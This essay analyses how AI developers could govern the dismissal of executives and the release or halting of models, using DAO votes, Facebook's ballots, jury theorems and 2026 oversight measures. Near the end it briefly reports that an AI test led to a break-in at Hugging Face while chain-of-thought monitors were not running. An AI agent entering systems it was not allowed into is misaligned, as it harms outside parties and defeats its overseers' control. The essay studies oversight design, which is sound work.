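Fetch.ai's votes were more than a formality, because all three would have failed if holders of another 5% of the eligible tokens had stayed away. Ocean's holders did not get a vote. After the other two communities voted, Ocean's co-founder Bruce Pon said he was glad they had "cleared this hurdle", according to *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024). Each OCEAN token was to be converted into 0.433226 of the new token, and Mayer Brown warned that unconverted OCEAN could be worthless.

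Under the Alliance's planned rules, admitting a new member, issuing more tokens or changing the constitution of the governing council needed approval from two thirds of the council and a majority of token holders, then ratification by each of the three projects' foundations. Each of these five bodies could block a decision, which made it what George Tsebelis calls a veto player. The first council was to have four members, two of them from Ocean. Approval would take three votes, so Ocean's pair could block any of these decisions on the council as well as through their foundation.

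These rules limited how the Alliance could change itself, but they did not stop members from leaving. On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned "effective immediately", saying it needed independent control of its token's economics, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Ocean also invited exchanges to consider listing OCEAN again.

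The Alliance's board replied that Ocean appeared to have broken its contracts with the other two members. It then suspended the bridge, the software through which holders converted OCEAN into the shared token, while it sought clarification from Ocean. The board's statement, published by the Superintelligence Alliance, mentions no vote on the suspension. The board did ask its lawyers whether it could let the community decide what to do with 110 million FET set aside for conversions that had not yet happened. Ocean's foundation decided to leave and the board decided to suspend the bridge, each on its own authority, although both decisions affected token holders.

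The two sides also disagreed about who controlled tokens that Ocean had reserved "for community incentives". In *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, the Superintelligence Alliance asked which vote had authorised the conversion of 661 million OCEAN into FET on 1 July 2025, and who had chosen the keyholders. According to the Alliance, Ocean said the tokens belonged to oceanDAO, a separate body that the foundation did not control. In June, oceanDAO had moved its assets to a company structure in the Cayman Islands. Pon was the structure's sole director and one of several keyholders.

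This is one party's account of a dispute that already involved lawyers. If the figures are right, 661 million OCEAN became about 286 million FET at the merger's exchange rate. Voters cast fewer than 248 million FET in each of Fetch.ai's three votes. If the keyholders could have voted with the whole amount, they might have decided a similar question alone, using tokens meant for the community.

### Facebook's 30% rule

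Facebook tried voting on a far larger scale and gave each user one vote. In February 2009, it promised users an "unprecedented role" in setting its policies (Facebook, 2009). The company would publish each proposed change and invite comments for 30 days. If 7,000 users commented, the change went to a vote, according to a letter to Facebook from EPIC, an American privacy group. The result bound Facebook only if more than 30% of active registered users took part.

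Facebook held three votes. The table compares turnout with the approximate number of users at the time.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | What voters preferred | What Facebook did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | 60 million | New policies, by about 75% | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | Old policies, by 87% | Adopted the new ones |
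| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million | Old policies, by 88% | Adopted the new ones |

In 2009 voters backed Facebook's own proposal. The company waived the 30% turnout rule and treated the result as valid, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported. In June 2012 voters opposed the company's proposed changes, and Facebook applied the rule. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's announcement that it would adopt the changes that day. Facebook's published terms allowed this, but over the three votes users got their way only when they agreed with the company.

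Facebook's last ballot included a proposal to end voting. The company announced the proposal on 21 November 2012, arguing that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Facebook, 2012) gave users until 28 November to comment, and a seven-day vote followed. Schrage (2012), writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 589,141 people voted to keep the existing policies. The ballot covered a package of changes, so some of them may not have been defending the right to vote. Facebook adopted the package and abolished voting.

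Facebook did try to get people to vote by emailing users and putting notices in their news feeds. The subject was also dull, and in 2009 the old and new documents overlapped so much that the Los Angeles Times thought it took an hour to work out what the vote was about. A decision on a dangerous AI model might attract more interest, but a 30% turnout would still be an extremely high target. Even Uniswap's quorum of 4%, applied to a billion users, would have required 40 million votes in favour, about 60 times the number of people who voted in December 2012.

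Users' comments achieved more than their votes did that year. Nearly 600,000 votes could not make Facebook keep a policy, but Schrage reported that comments, together with discussions with regulators, led the company to clarify how it would share data with its affiliates. A few people could persuade it to change a sentence by explaining a problem in detail.

### Asking a thousand people

AI companies have since avoided the turnout problem by recruiting a sample of people instead of inviting everyone. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults which rules a chatbot should follow, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used an online tool called Polis, where they could vote on short statements and add their own. Researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, turned the widely supported ones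 into a list of principles called a "constitution", and trained a small model on it.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than the one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic had not promised to use the results, but it chose to add a principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, when it released the commercial model Claude 3 in 2024.

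OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also in 2023, gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to help set rules for AI behaviour. OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments would not bind it. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested and rejected or postponed others.

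Facebook's owner, Meta, has also consulted the public again, but without votes that could bind it. In 2023 it worked with Stanford University on a forum in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed how AI chatbots should behave.

A recruited sample has advantages over Facebook's ballots because participants can resemble the wider population and receive an explanation of the issue before they answer. But the company still chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. All these exercises concerned how a chatbot should behave, such as what it should refuse or how neutral it should be. None covered whether the company should release the chatbot or who should run the company.

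### Leadership and release remain untested

Users have no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest thing to a wider electorate at either company is Anthropic's employees, who vote on a few special matters through their Class E shares.

There is therefore no direct evidence on whether a large electorate would choose a good chief executive for an AI developer or hold back a dangerous model. The failures at Facebook and the Alliance are better evidence of how organisers write the rules than of how well voters judge. Facebook's users may have been right about their privacy, and nobody asked Ocean's token holders for their views.

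Facebook's promise to its users was in policies that it could rewrite. An AI developer could protect voters' rights better by putting them in its charter, attached to a special-class share, and requiring the voters' consent to any change to those rights. But if the charter copied Facebook's 30% turnout rule, a vote like the one in December 2012 would still fall short by more than 299 million people.

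## Can a large vote make urgent or confidential safety decisions?

Large votes are poorly suited to urgent or confidential safety decisions. Facebook's users had a week to vote on a policy that anyone could read, but an AI developer may have only hours to decide, and the evidence may be dangerous to publish. The usual remedy is to give such decisions to a smaller group, which restores some of the unilateral power that voting was supposed to remove. The number of people who should have to agree also depends on whether they are releasing a model or halting one.

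### The most optimistic actor decides

When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the step will be taken if any one of them thinks it wise. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He expected little harm, but the rabbits became the country's most hated pests. Many other people could have brought rabbits to Australia before him and had not.

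In their model, each actor estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each actor has probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of *N* independent actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single actor goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about 50% of the time. This happens even though no actor is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise with the number of actors.

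The unilateralist's curse does not arise when one board alone can approve a release, because nobody else can go ahead without it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, although everyone would then depend on that person's judgement. The curse applies more closely to the AI industry than to a single company. If five developers have similar models and four hold theirs back, the fifth can still release its own, and no vote inside the other four can stop it.

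Vetoes cause the reverse problem. When any one of several bodies can block a step, the most pessimistic one decides, so good steps are blocked too often.

### Five bodies judging one model

Suppose an AI developer has five independent bodies, such as a board, a trust, a safety committee, a staff council and a users' assembly. If a model is too dangerous to release, each body has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release. If a model already on sale needs to be halted, each body has a 70% chance of recognising this.

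| Bodies that must agree | Chance of the harmful release | Chance of the needed halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 41% | 99.8% |
| Any two | 8% | 97% |
| Three, a majority | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five | 0.001% | 17% |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9⁵, and the 0.001% is 0.1⁵. The figure for a majority is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five bodies are wrong.

These figures support requiring unanimity to release a model but letting any one body halt it. Unanimity almost rules out the harmful release, but requiring it for a halt would leave the dangerous model on sale about five times in six. Letting any one body halt the model would nearly always take it off sale, though it gives each body a unilateral power.

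That power produces false alarms. If each body has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, letting any one body order a halt would stop the model 41% of the time. Requiring two bodies to agree cuts this to 8% and still produces 97% of the needed halts. Requiring unanimity for releases would also block 41% of safe models. A developer can usually resubmit a safe model or restart one after a needless halt, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied. A needless halt still does harm, however, if a hospital, for example, relies on the model.

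The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this trade-off with two reviewers in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). If either reviewer can approve a project alone, more bad projects pass, and if both must approve it, more good ones are rejected. Each arrangement is better in some circumstances. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the analysis to committees and included the cost of evaluating projects, which also affects how many reviewers are worth consulting.

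### If the five copy one another

Members of a real voting body would probably not judge independently, because they would read the same test results and listen to the same experts. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a standard model of such dependence, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π².

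Applied to the five bodies, with each copying the leader half the time, the model gives a correlation of 0.25 and these results:

| Bodies that must agree | Harmful release, independent | Harmful release, half copied | Needed halt, independent | Needed halt, half copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 41% | 30% | 99.8% | 97% |
| Three | 0.9% | 6% | 84% | 75% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0.5% | 17% | 31% |

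Unanimity still gives the best protection against a harmful release, but the risk is now about 500 times higher than if the bodies decided independently. A unanimous halt becomes more likely because bodies that copy the same leader agree more often. If they always copied, every voting rule would give a 10% chance of the harmful release and a 70% chance of the halt, the same as a single body. A developer therefore gains much less than it might expect from five committees that all rely on one memo from its safety team.

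### When a larger crowd is more likely to be right

The best-known argument for large votes is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it applies when:

- one of two options is correct;
- every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and equally so;
- the votes are statistically independent.

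The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. But if each is right only 49% of the time, a majority of 10,001 is right about 2% of the time. If voters guess at random, the majority is right half the time, whatever the size of the group.

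A secret ballot does not make votes independent, because voters may have seen the same misleading evidence. In a more realistic version of the theorem that allows for this, even an enormous crowd is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If management's summary of a safety test misled voters one time in five, a million voters relying on it would be wrong about one time in five.

Copying can do as much damage even when few voters copy. Suppose 200 of 1,200 voters copy a leader who is wrong. The other 1,000 judge for themselves, and 600 get it right. The vote is tied at 600 each, and with any more copiers the leader's mistake would probably win. A larger electorate would not help if the same proportion copied. Karge's equivalent limit on the correlation between votes is less than 0.03 in this case, which would be hard to notice in practice.

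*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that an advertising campaign can have the same effect as a leader. DAO voters can often both follow a prominent delegate and see the running total, so thousands of votes may reflect only a few independent judgements.

### Hours against days

Cryptocurrency projects have often had to decide who may stop an attack in progress. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 interventions whose timing they could verify. Small groups of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while full votes took days to weeks.

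Elem and Talmon compare arrangements by expected harm. For each arrangement, they multiply the time it takes to act by the damage per hour, add the disruption from the halt itself, and multiply the total by the probability of an incident. They then add the harm of letting a few people hold emergency powers, which counts even if no incident occurs.

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being faulty, and a faulty model would cause $1 million of damage an hour. If it were faulty, a council that took 90 minutes to halt it would allow $1.5 million of damage, and an 11-day vote would allow $264 million. If halting the model were equally disruptive either way, the council would be worth having as long as people put the extra cost of its power below about $26 million. Nobody can price that power with much confidence, as Elem and Talmon acknowledge, but the example shows why few people would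 want to wait for the vote.

An 11-day vote that began when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026 would have finished after the Hugging Face break-in. If someone had told the voters about the 27 June decision to continue, a vote that began that day could have finished on 8 July, just in time.

The usual remedy is an emergency council. Arbitrum, the blockchain network whose foundation spent tokens before a vote in 2023, has a Security Council of 12 people elected by token holders. In April 2026 thieves stole at least $293 million from the Kelp project. Three days later, the council announced that it had frozen about $71 million in Ethereum's currency that was linked to the attack, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). Nine of the 12 members had voted in favour after hours of debate. Critics asked how a network could call itself decentralised if a council could freeze funds.

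Arbitrum left the next decision about the money to a wider vote. A quick freeze followed by a vote has worked elsewhere. When thieves stole $220 million on a network called Sui in 2025, the operators who process its transactions froze $162 million by refusing transfers from the thieves' accounts. A vote then approved recovering the money, with 90.9% of the network's stake in favour.

A later vote restrains an emergency council only if voters can still reverse what the council did. They can end a halt, but they cannot undo a release once people have copied the weights. An AI developer's emergency council should therefore be able to halt a model but not release one. It would also have to act earlier than Arbitrum's council did, because nobody can freeze a stolen copy of a model.

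Like a veto, later approval needs a rule for people who do not vote, because low turnout could otherwise return a dangerous model to sale or keep a safe one off the market. Even a successful vote may barely reach its quorum. In December 2026 Arbitrum's holders were voting on a different set of frozen funds, connected with a hack of Binance. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million votes in favour, only 7% above the 150 million needed.

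Emergency powers also tend to last. Elem and Talmon note that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, and they recommend requiring councils to seek regular reauthorisation. But a fixed expiry date can also be dangerous. At Balancer, a token exchange, the power to pause some older pools of money had expired by November 2025, when an attack on them succeeded. Staff contained the loss in some newer pools, which they could still pause.

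### Evidence that voters cannot see

Publishing the evidence for a safety decision can cause harm. If a developer tells all its users about a security flaw, attackers may exploit it before engineers can fix it. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Evidence for dismissing an executive may identify colleagues who complained in confidence. Ilya Sutskever feared that his memo about Sam Altman would leak.

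Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that developed Arbitrum, argued that asking token holders about the freeze would have alerted the attackers, who would have moved the money first. His argument appears in CoinTurk's Turkish news report *Arbitrum’da 30.000 ETH’lik ani müdahale sonrası merkeziyet tartışması yeniden alevlendi*.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to keeping a secret, because one person is enough to leak it. If each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 11% with 12 people, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000.

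Voters could instead elect a dozen delegates who promise confidentiality, see the full evidence and vote on everyone's behalf. Those delegates would decide alone, much as a board does. Voters would struggle to hold the delegates to account because, without seeing the evidence, voters could not tell a careful decision from a careless one. Management would also gain influence if it chose which delegates to trust or which documents to show them.

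Publishing the evidence later would help in some cases. A developer could announce immediately that the delegates had voted 8 to 4 and release the file once engineers had repaired the flaw. But instructions for making a pathogen might never be safe to publish, and staff complaints might stay private for years.

Secrecy can also hide wrongdoing. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam. Most people with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak, yet many now think he was right. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote including outsiders might have supported him, and that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than harmful ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online response, argues that acting without permission has usually been beneficial, and cites Bostrom and colleagues'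 concession that history does not clearly support their view. The objection has some force at an AI developer, where most of a confidential panel might want to hide a danger. Rules that let a single delegate take evidence to a regulator would reduce that risk without making the evidence public.

### Specialists and ordinary voters

Adding voters can make a decision worse if the new ones know much less. A majority of three independent specialists, each right 90% of the time, is right 97% of the time. If two people who are each right 55% of the time join them, the figure falls to 93%. About 360 such people voting without the specialists would match the original three, provided they judged independently. Independence would be hard to achieve when the question is technical and voters have only a single official summary.

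One response is to give competent people more votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold unless votes are weighted by something related to competence, with everyone keeping at least one vote. Whoever set the weights would have a good deal of control over the result. The weighting could also favour people with a commercial interest, because many of those best able to judge an advanced model work for a company that sells one.

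An organiser could instead convene a citizens' panel by drawing 100 people by lot, paying them for their time and having specialists with opposing views brief them over several days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually improves people's judgement, although it can spread misleading evidence and make their errors more alike.

If the panel's vote were binding, 51 of its 100 members could decide for everyone else, and the organiser who chose the specialists could influence the whole panel. Recruiting and briefing members would take weeks, so the panel could advise on how much risk a developer should accept, but not on whether to shut down a model the same day.

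### Why ask more people at all?

Condorcet's theorem applies to questions with a correct answer, and some safety decisions do not have one. Tests can show whether a model can write a computer virus, but how much of that risk to accept for cheaper medical advice depends partly on what people value. Those who bear the risk have a claim to be heard, even if specialists understand the model better. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three actors who can take a step favour it, but almost all of the millions of people affected oppose it. They suggest that it may be morally better to count the views of those millions.

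The philosopher David Estlund, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, accepts that some people are more competent than others. But he argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could reasonably refuse to be ruled by them.

A wider group may also know things that specialists do not. A teacher may notice that pupils trust a chatbot's false answers, and a small business may find that an agent has deleted its files. People with different experience are also less likely to all make the same mistake. A developer could collect most of this information through reports without holding a vote, but a vote makes the information harder to ignore.

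Large electorates might also resist investors better than a board would. An investor who wants an early release has to persuade only a few directors. Persuading 50,000 users is harder if they cannot sell their votes, though a well-funded advertising campaign might succeed.

These advantages matter most for decisions that can wait and that voters can discuss openly, such as who sits on the emergency council, how long a halt may last and what should trigger one. Elem and Talmon recommend publishing the criteria for intervention before any incident. For example, users could vote in January to require the council to halt any test in which agents enter an outside company's systems. If a break-in happened in July, the council could apply that rule within an hour of hearing about it.

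## How would each arrangement handle the same two decisions?

In the first case, four directors of an AI developer want to dismiss its chief executive today. In the second, its managers want to release a model that the safety staff think they should hold back. At Anthropic, or at an ordinary company whose shares are widely spread, the four directors could dismiss the chief executive within hours, but at OpenAI they would need allies. The safety staff would have to persuade somebody else to stop the release, because none of the arrangements gives them a vote.

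The ordinary company in the tables below has seven directors, and if a founder controls it, that founder is also the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic follow their own rules. Voters use Uniswap's binding timetable, which takes at least 11 days, and hold a special-class share through a legal organisation. A guarantee is legal if a court or an attorney general could enforce it, technical if software enforces it, and customary if the company could end it by changing a policy or a habit.

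### Dismissing the chief executive today

| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who must agree | Who can reverse it | Shortest time | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company, many owners | A director | Four of seven directors | The board, or stockholders by replacing it | Hours | Legal |
| Ordinary company, controlling founder | A director | Four of seven directors (at SpaceX, the founder) | The founder, by replacing directors | Hours, and the same to reverse | Legal |
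| Nonprofit control (OpenAI) | A director of OpenAI Group | Six of its eight non-employee directors | The Group's board, or the Foundation by replacing it | Hours with six votes, longer with four | Legal |
| Public benefit corporation with a trust (Anthropic) | A director | Four of seven directors | The board, or the trust by replacing its four directors | Hours | Legal |
| Voters replace the board | A delegate with enough votes | A majority of votes cast, with a quorum | A new vote | 11 days | Technical for the count, legal for the dismissal |
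| Voters can veto the board | A director | Four of seven directors, and the voters | The board, unless the veto also covers appointments | 11 days | Technical for the count, legal for the veto |

Four directors were enough to remove OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. If Elon Musk's expert witness described the current bylaws correctly, four directors would now need two more of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to vote with them.

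They too could go through the OpenAI Foundation. With Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, they would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes, just enough to replace two dissenters on OpenAI Group's board. The plan would fail if any one of the six changed sides, as Ilya Sutskever did.

Anthropic's trustees might learn of a dismissal before it happened. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's original terms entitled it to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. If that right survived the listing and covers a dismissal, the trustees could replace one of their directors before the vote, which might be enough to defeat a motion with only four votes in favour.

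When a founder controls the company, the directors' legally guaranteed power to dismiss is of little use to them, because the law also guarantees the founder's power to replace them.

If voters have a veto, the board needs their consent to dismiss the chief executive but not to rehire the same person, unless the rules also cover appointments. The chief executive could also use the 11 days to find out who complained, since they would still be in office with access to staff and records.

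### Releasing a model over the safety staff's objections

| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who must agree | Who can reverse it | Shortest time | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company, many owners | Management | Nobody else, unless the board reserves the decision | The board | Same day | Legal: the board can overrule management. Customary: safety review |
| Ordinary company, controlling founder | Management | In practice, the founder | The founder, or the board until the founder replaces it | Same day | Legal: the founder's votes. Customary: safety review |
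| Nonprofit control (OpenAI) | Management | The Safety and Security Committee, by approving or at least not objecting | The committee or the Group's board | Same day, once the committee has finished | Legal: the committee's power to halt. Customary: most of the Preparedness Framework |
| Public benefit corporation with a trust (Anthropic) | Management | Nobody else, on the published terms | The board | Same day | Legal: the board's power and the trust's choice of directors. Customary: most of the safety policy |
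| Voters replace the board | Management, through a delegate | A majority of votes cast, with a quorum | A new vote | 11 days | Technical: the count, and a server lock that engineers could remove. Legal: the voters' rights |
| Voters can veto the board | Management | The board and the voters | The board | 11 days | The same as when voters replace the board |

"Reverse" here means withdrawing a model that still runs only on the company's own servers.

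Anthropic has the most elaborate rules for choosing directors, but, as Stokel-Walker noted, no clear rule requires management to bring them a disputed release. Its prospectus warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The directors may therefore side with the safety staff if a dispute reaches them. Safety staff could take their objection to the board's safety and risk committee, or to the trustees, who could threaten to replace directors, but by then management might already have released the model.

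One advantage of OpenAI's committee is that it can oppose a release without trying to remove the person who wants it. Dismissing Altman in 2023 threatened the whole company. A committee that halts one model leaves everyone in their jobs and can reverse its decision the next week.

The two decisions may also be part of the same dispute. If four directors want the chief executive gone because he is about to release a dangerous model, the board of an ordinary company can order him to hold it and then dismiss him in the same meeting. If voters have to approve the dismissal but not the release, he can release the model on the first of the 11 days. A board's speed makes a careless dismissal easier, but it also lets directors back their safety staff before a model is released.

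### Limits that leave daily work with managers

A company could restrain its directors without asking thousands of people to run it, for example by requiring a second body's consent. If a majority of Anthropic's five trustees had to approve a dismissal, it would take four directors and three trustees rather than four directors alone. But three trustees could then keep a chief executive whom all seven directors wanted to dismiss. The trustees might also be a weaker check than they appear, because they choose four of the directors. At OpenAI, nine people sit on both boards, so requiring the Foundation's consent would add little more than the views of Kolter and Christiano.

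An outsider could also take control of the second body. According to KSL, Anthropic's filing describes what would happen if the trust's special share passed to someone not bound by its mission. The new holder would choose most of the directors, although they would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions.

Provisional dismissal would still let the board act quickly. Four directors could suspend the chief executive at once and appoint a replacement, and a second body would then have 14 days to confirm the decision or reinstate him. In 2023, Altman would have had a hearing before people who had not already voted against him. The directors could also have presented Sutskever's memo to the second body in confidence, if that body was small.

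Fourteen days is long enough for a campaign to reinstate the chief executive. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft needed only five to bring Altman back, and the second body would have faced the same threat of resignations. The rules must also cover what happens if that body reaches no decision. Whether the default is reinstatement or dismissal, the side it favours can win by staying away and denying the body a quorum. During the 14 days, the interim chief executive should not be able to release a model.

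Members could instead have the power to recall directors after a decision. The directors could still act the same day, but they would know that they might soon have to defend themselves. Recall would come too late to prevent a release, and a popular chief executive could use it to regain his job. A limit on recalls would only partly protect against this. OpenAI Group's investors can remove no more than a third of the directors in twelve months, which would mean two on a board of seven. If that board had voted 4 to 3 for dismissal, members could replace two of the four and turn the vote into 5 to 2 against. The dismissal would survive only if at least six directors had supported it. If members could sell their votes, a few large holders might control the recall, just as a few large holders control most DAOs.

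Elected seats would include other people in a decision before it is made. Adding two staff directors to a board of seven raises a majority of the full board from four to five, so the original four would need at least one more vote if every director attended. Under Delaware's default quorum, three of the nine could still decide at a meeting of five, so the bylaws would have to require a majority of all seats for a dismissal. With the disputed model, a staff director could tell the board about an objection that management had left out of its summary.

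But staff directors would depend on the chief executive for their pay and promotion, and those with valuable shares might lose money if the company delayed a release. They would also owe the same fiduciary duty as other directors, so they could not vote just as their colleagues told them to. Directors elected by the public would not have an employer to please, but low turnout would be a problem. Fewer than 1% of users voted in each of Facebook's ballots, and with turnout that low, a well-organised company or campaign could fill a seat.

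For the disputed release, the most useful combination may be a rule that lets one body impose a halt but requires two to lift it. Under such a rule, if OpenAI's committee had known about the server crash of July 2026 and ordered a halt, neither management nor the committee could have restarted the tests alone.

If two bodies must agree to lift a halt, and one of them must be the body that ordered it, that body can keep a safe model off the market forever or demand something unrelated in return for its consent. If any two of three bodies can lift a halt, the other two can overrule the one that ordered it. That body could immediately order another halt, so the rules should require new evidence for a second one. The halt also wouldn't protect anyone for long if the other two bodies shared directors and both wanted to sell the model.

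### What outsiders can stop and what they can only reveal

All these designs depend on someone inside the company noticing a danger and telling the people who can act. In 2026, three checks gave outsiders a larger part in this, but none lets them stop a dismissal or a release.

Illinois went furthest in law. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties to adopt a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. Those duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They can also cover developers based outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models,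 according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The Illinois law requires an independent auditor to check each year whether the developer is following its own published safety framework. California and New York also require frameworks, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way of verifying compliance. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because it makes companies disclose information and does not, on its face, let the state decide which models are acceptable.

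The audit can therefore reveal a broken promise but cannot stop a release, and it may come months afterwards. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, since an auditor could find a company fully compliant with a policy that requires very little. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in its Preparedness Framework, but says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" in the narrower policy it wrote for California and the European Union.

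Other parts of the Act may help more in a dispute like the one over the model. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A company without a report would have to wait or break the law, although nobody has to approve the report. Morrison Foerster says that employees who raise safety concerns get confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

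The White House accord of 29 September has a broader aim but no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

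The auditor might have been useful at OpenAI in July. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations" that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor checking whether the monitoring worked could have discovered this beforehand.

The board committee is supposed to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The published accounts don't describe any power for the committee to halt a release. A committee can stop a release only if its company's board gives it that authority, and a founder may be able to undo its work. Musk signed for xAI. If its parent, SpaceX, creates such a committee, he will have enough votes to remove every member.

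Evaluators embedded in a company can learn much more than an annual auditor. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has given office space, company hardware and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. These employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what the company removed.

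METR had already shown that it would disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model was weak evidence. Its reviews of two sections of the August report are dated 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report. A company can release several models in that time. Embedded staff should be able to work faster, but they still have no vote.

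Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies choose their evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic also pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies run a joint business group.

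Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, safety staff who saw colleagues dismissed might hesitate to take an objection to an evaluator.

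If an evaluator did publish a warning before a release, the result would depend on who could act on it. OpenAI's committee could halt the model that day. Anthropic's board could do the same, and if it refused, the trustees could replace four of its members. At SpaceX, Musk would still decide whether to release the model.
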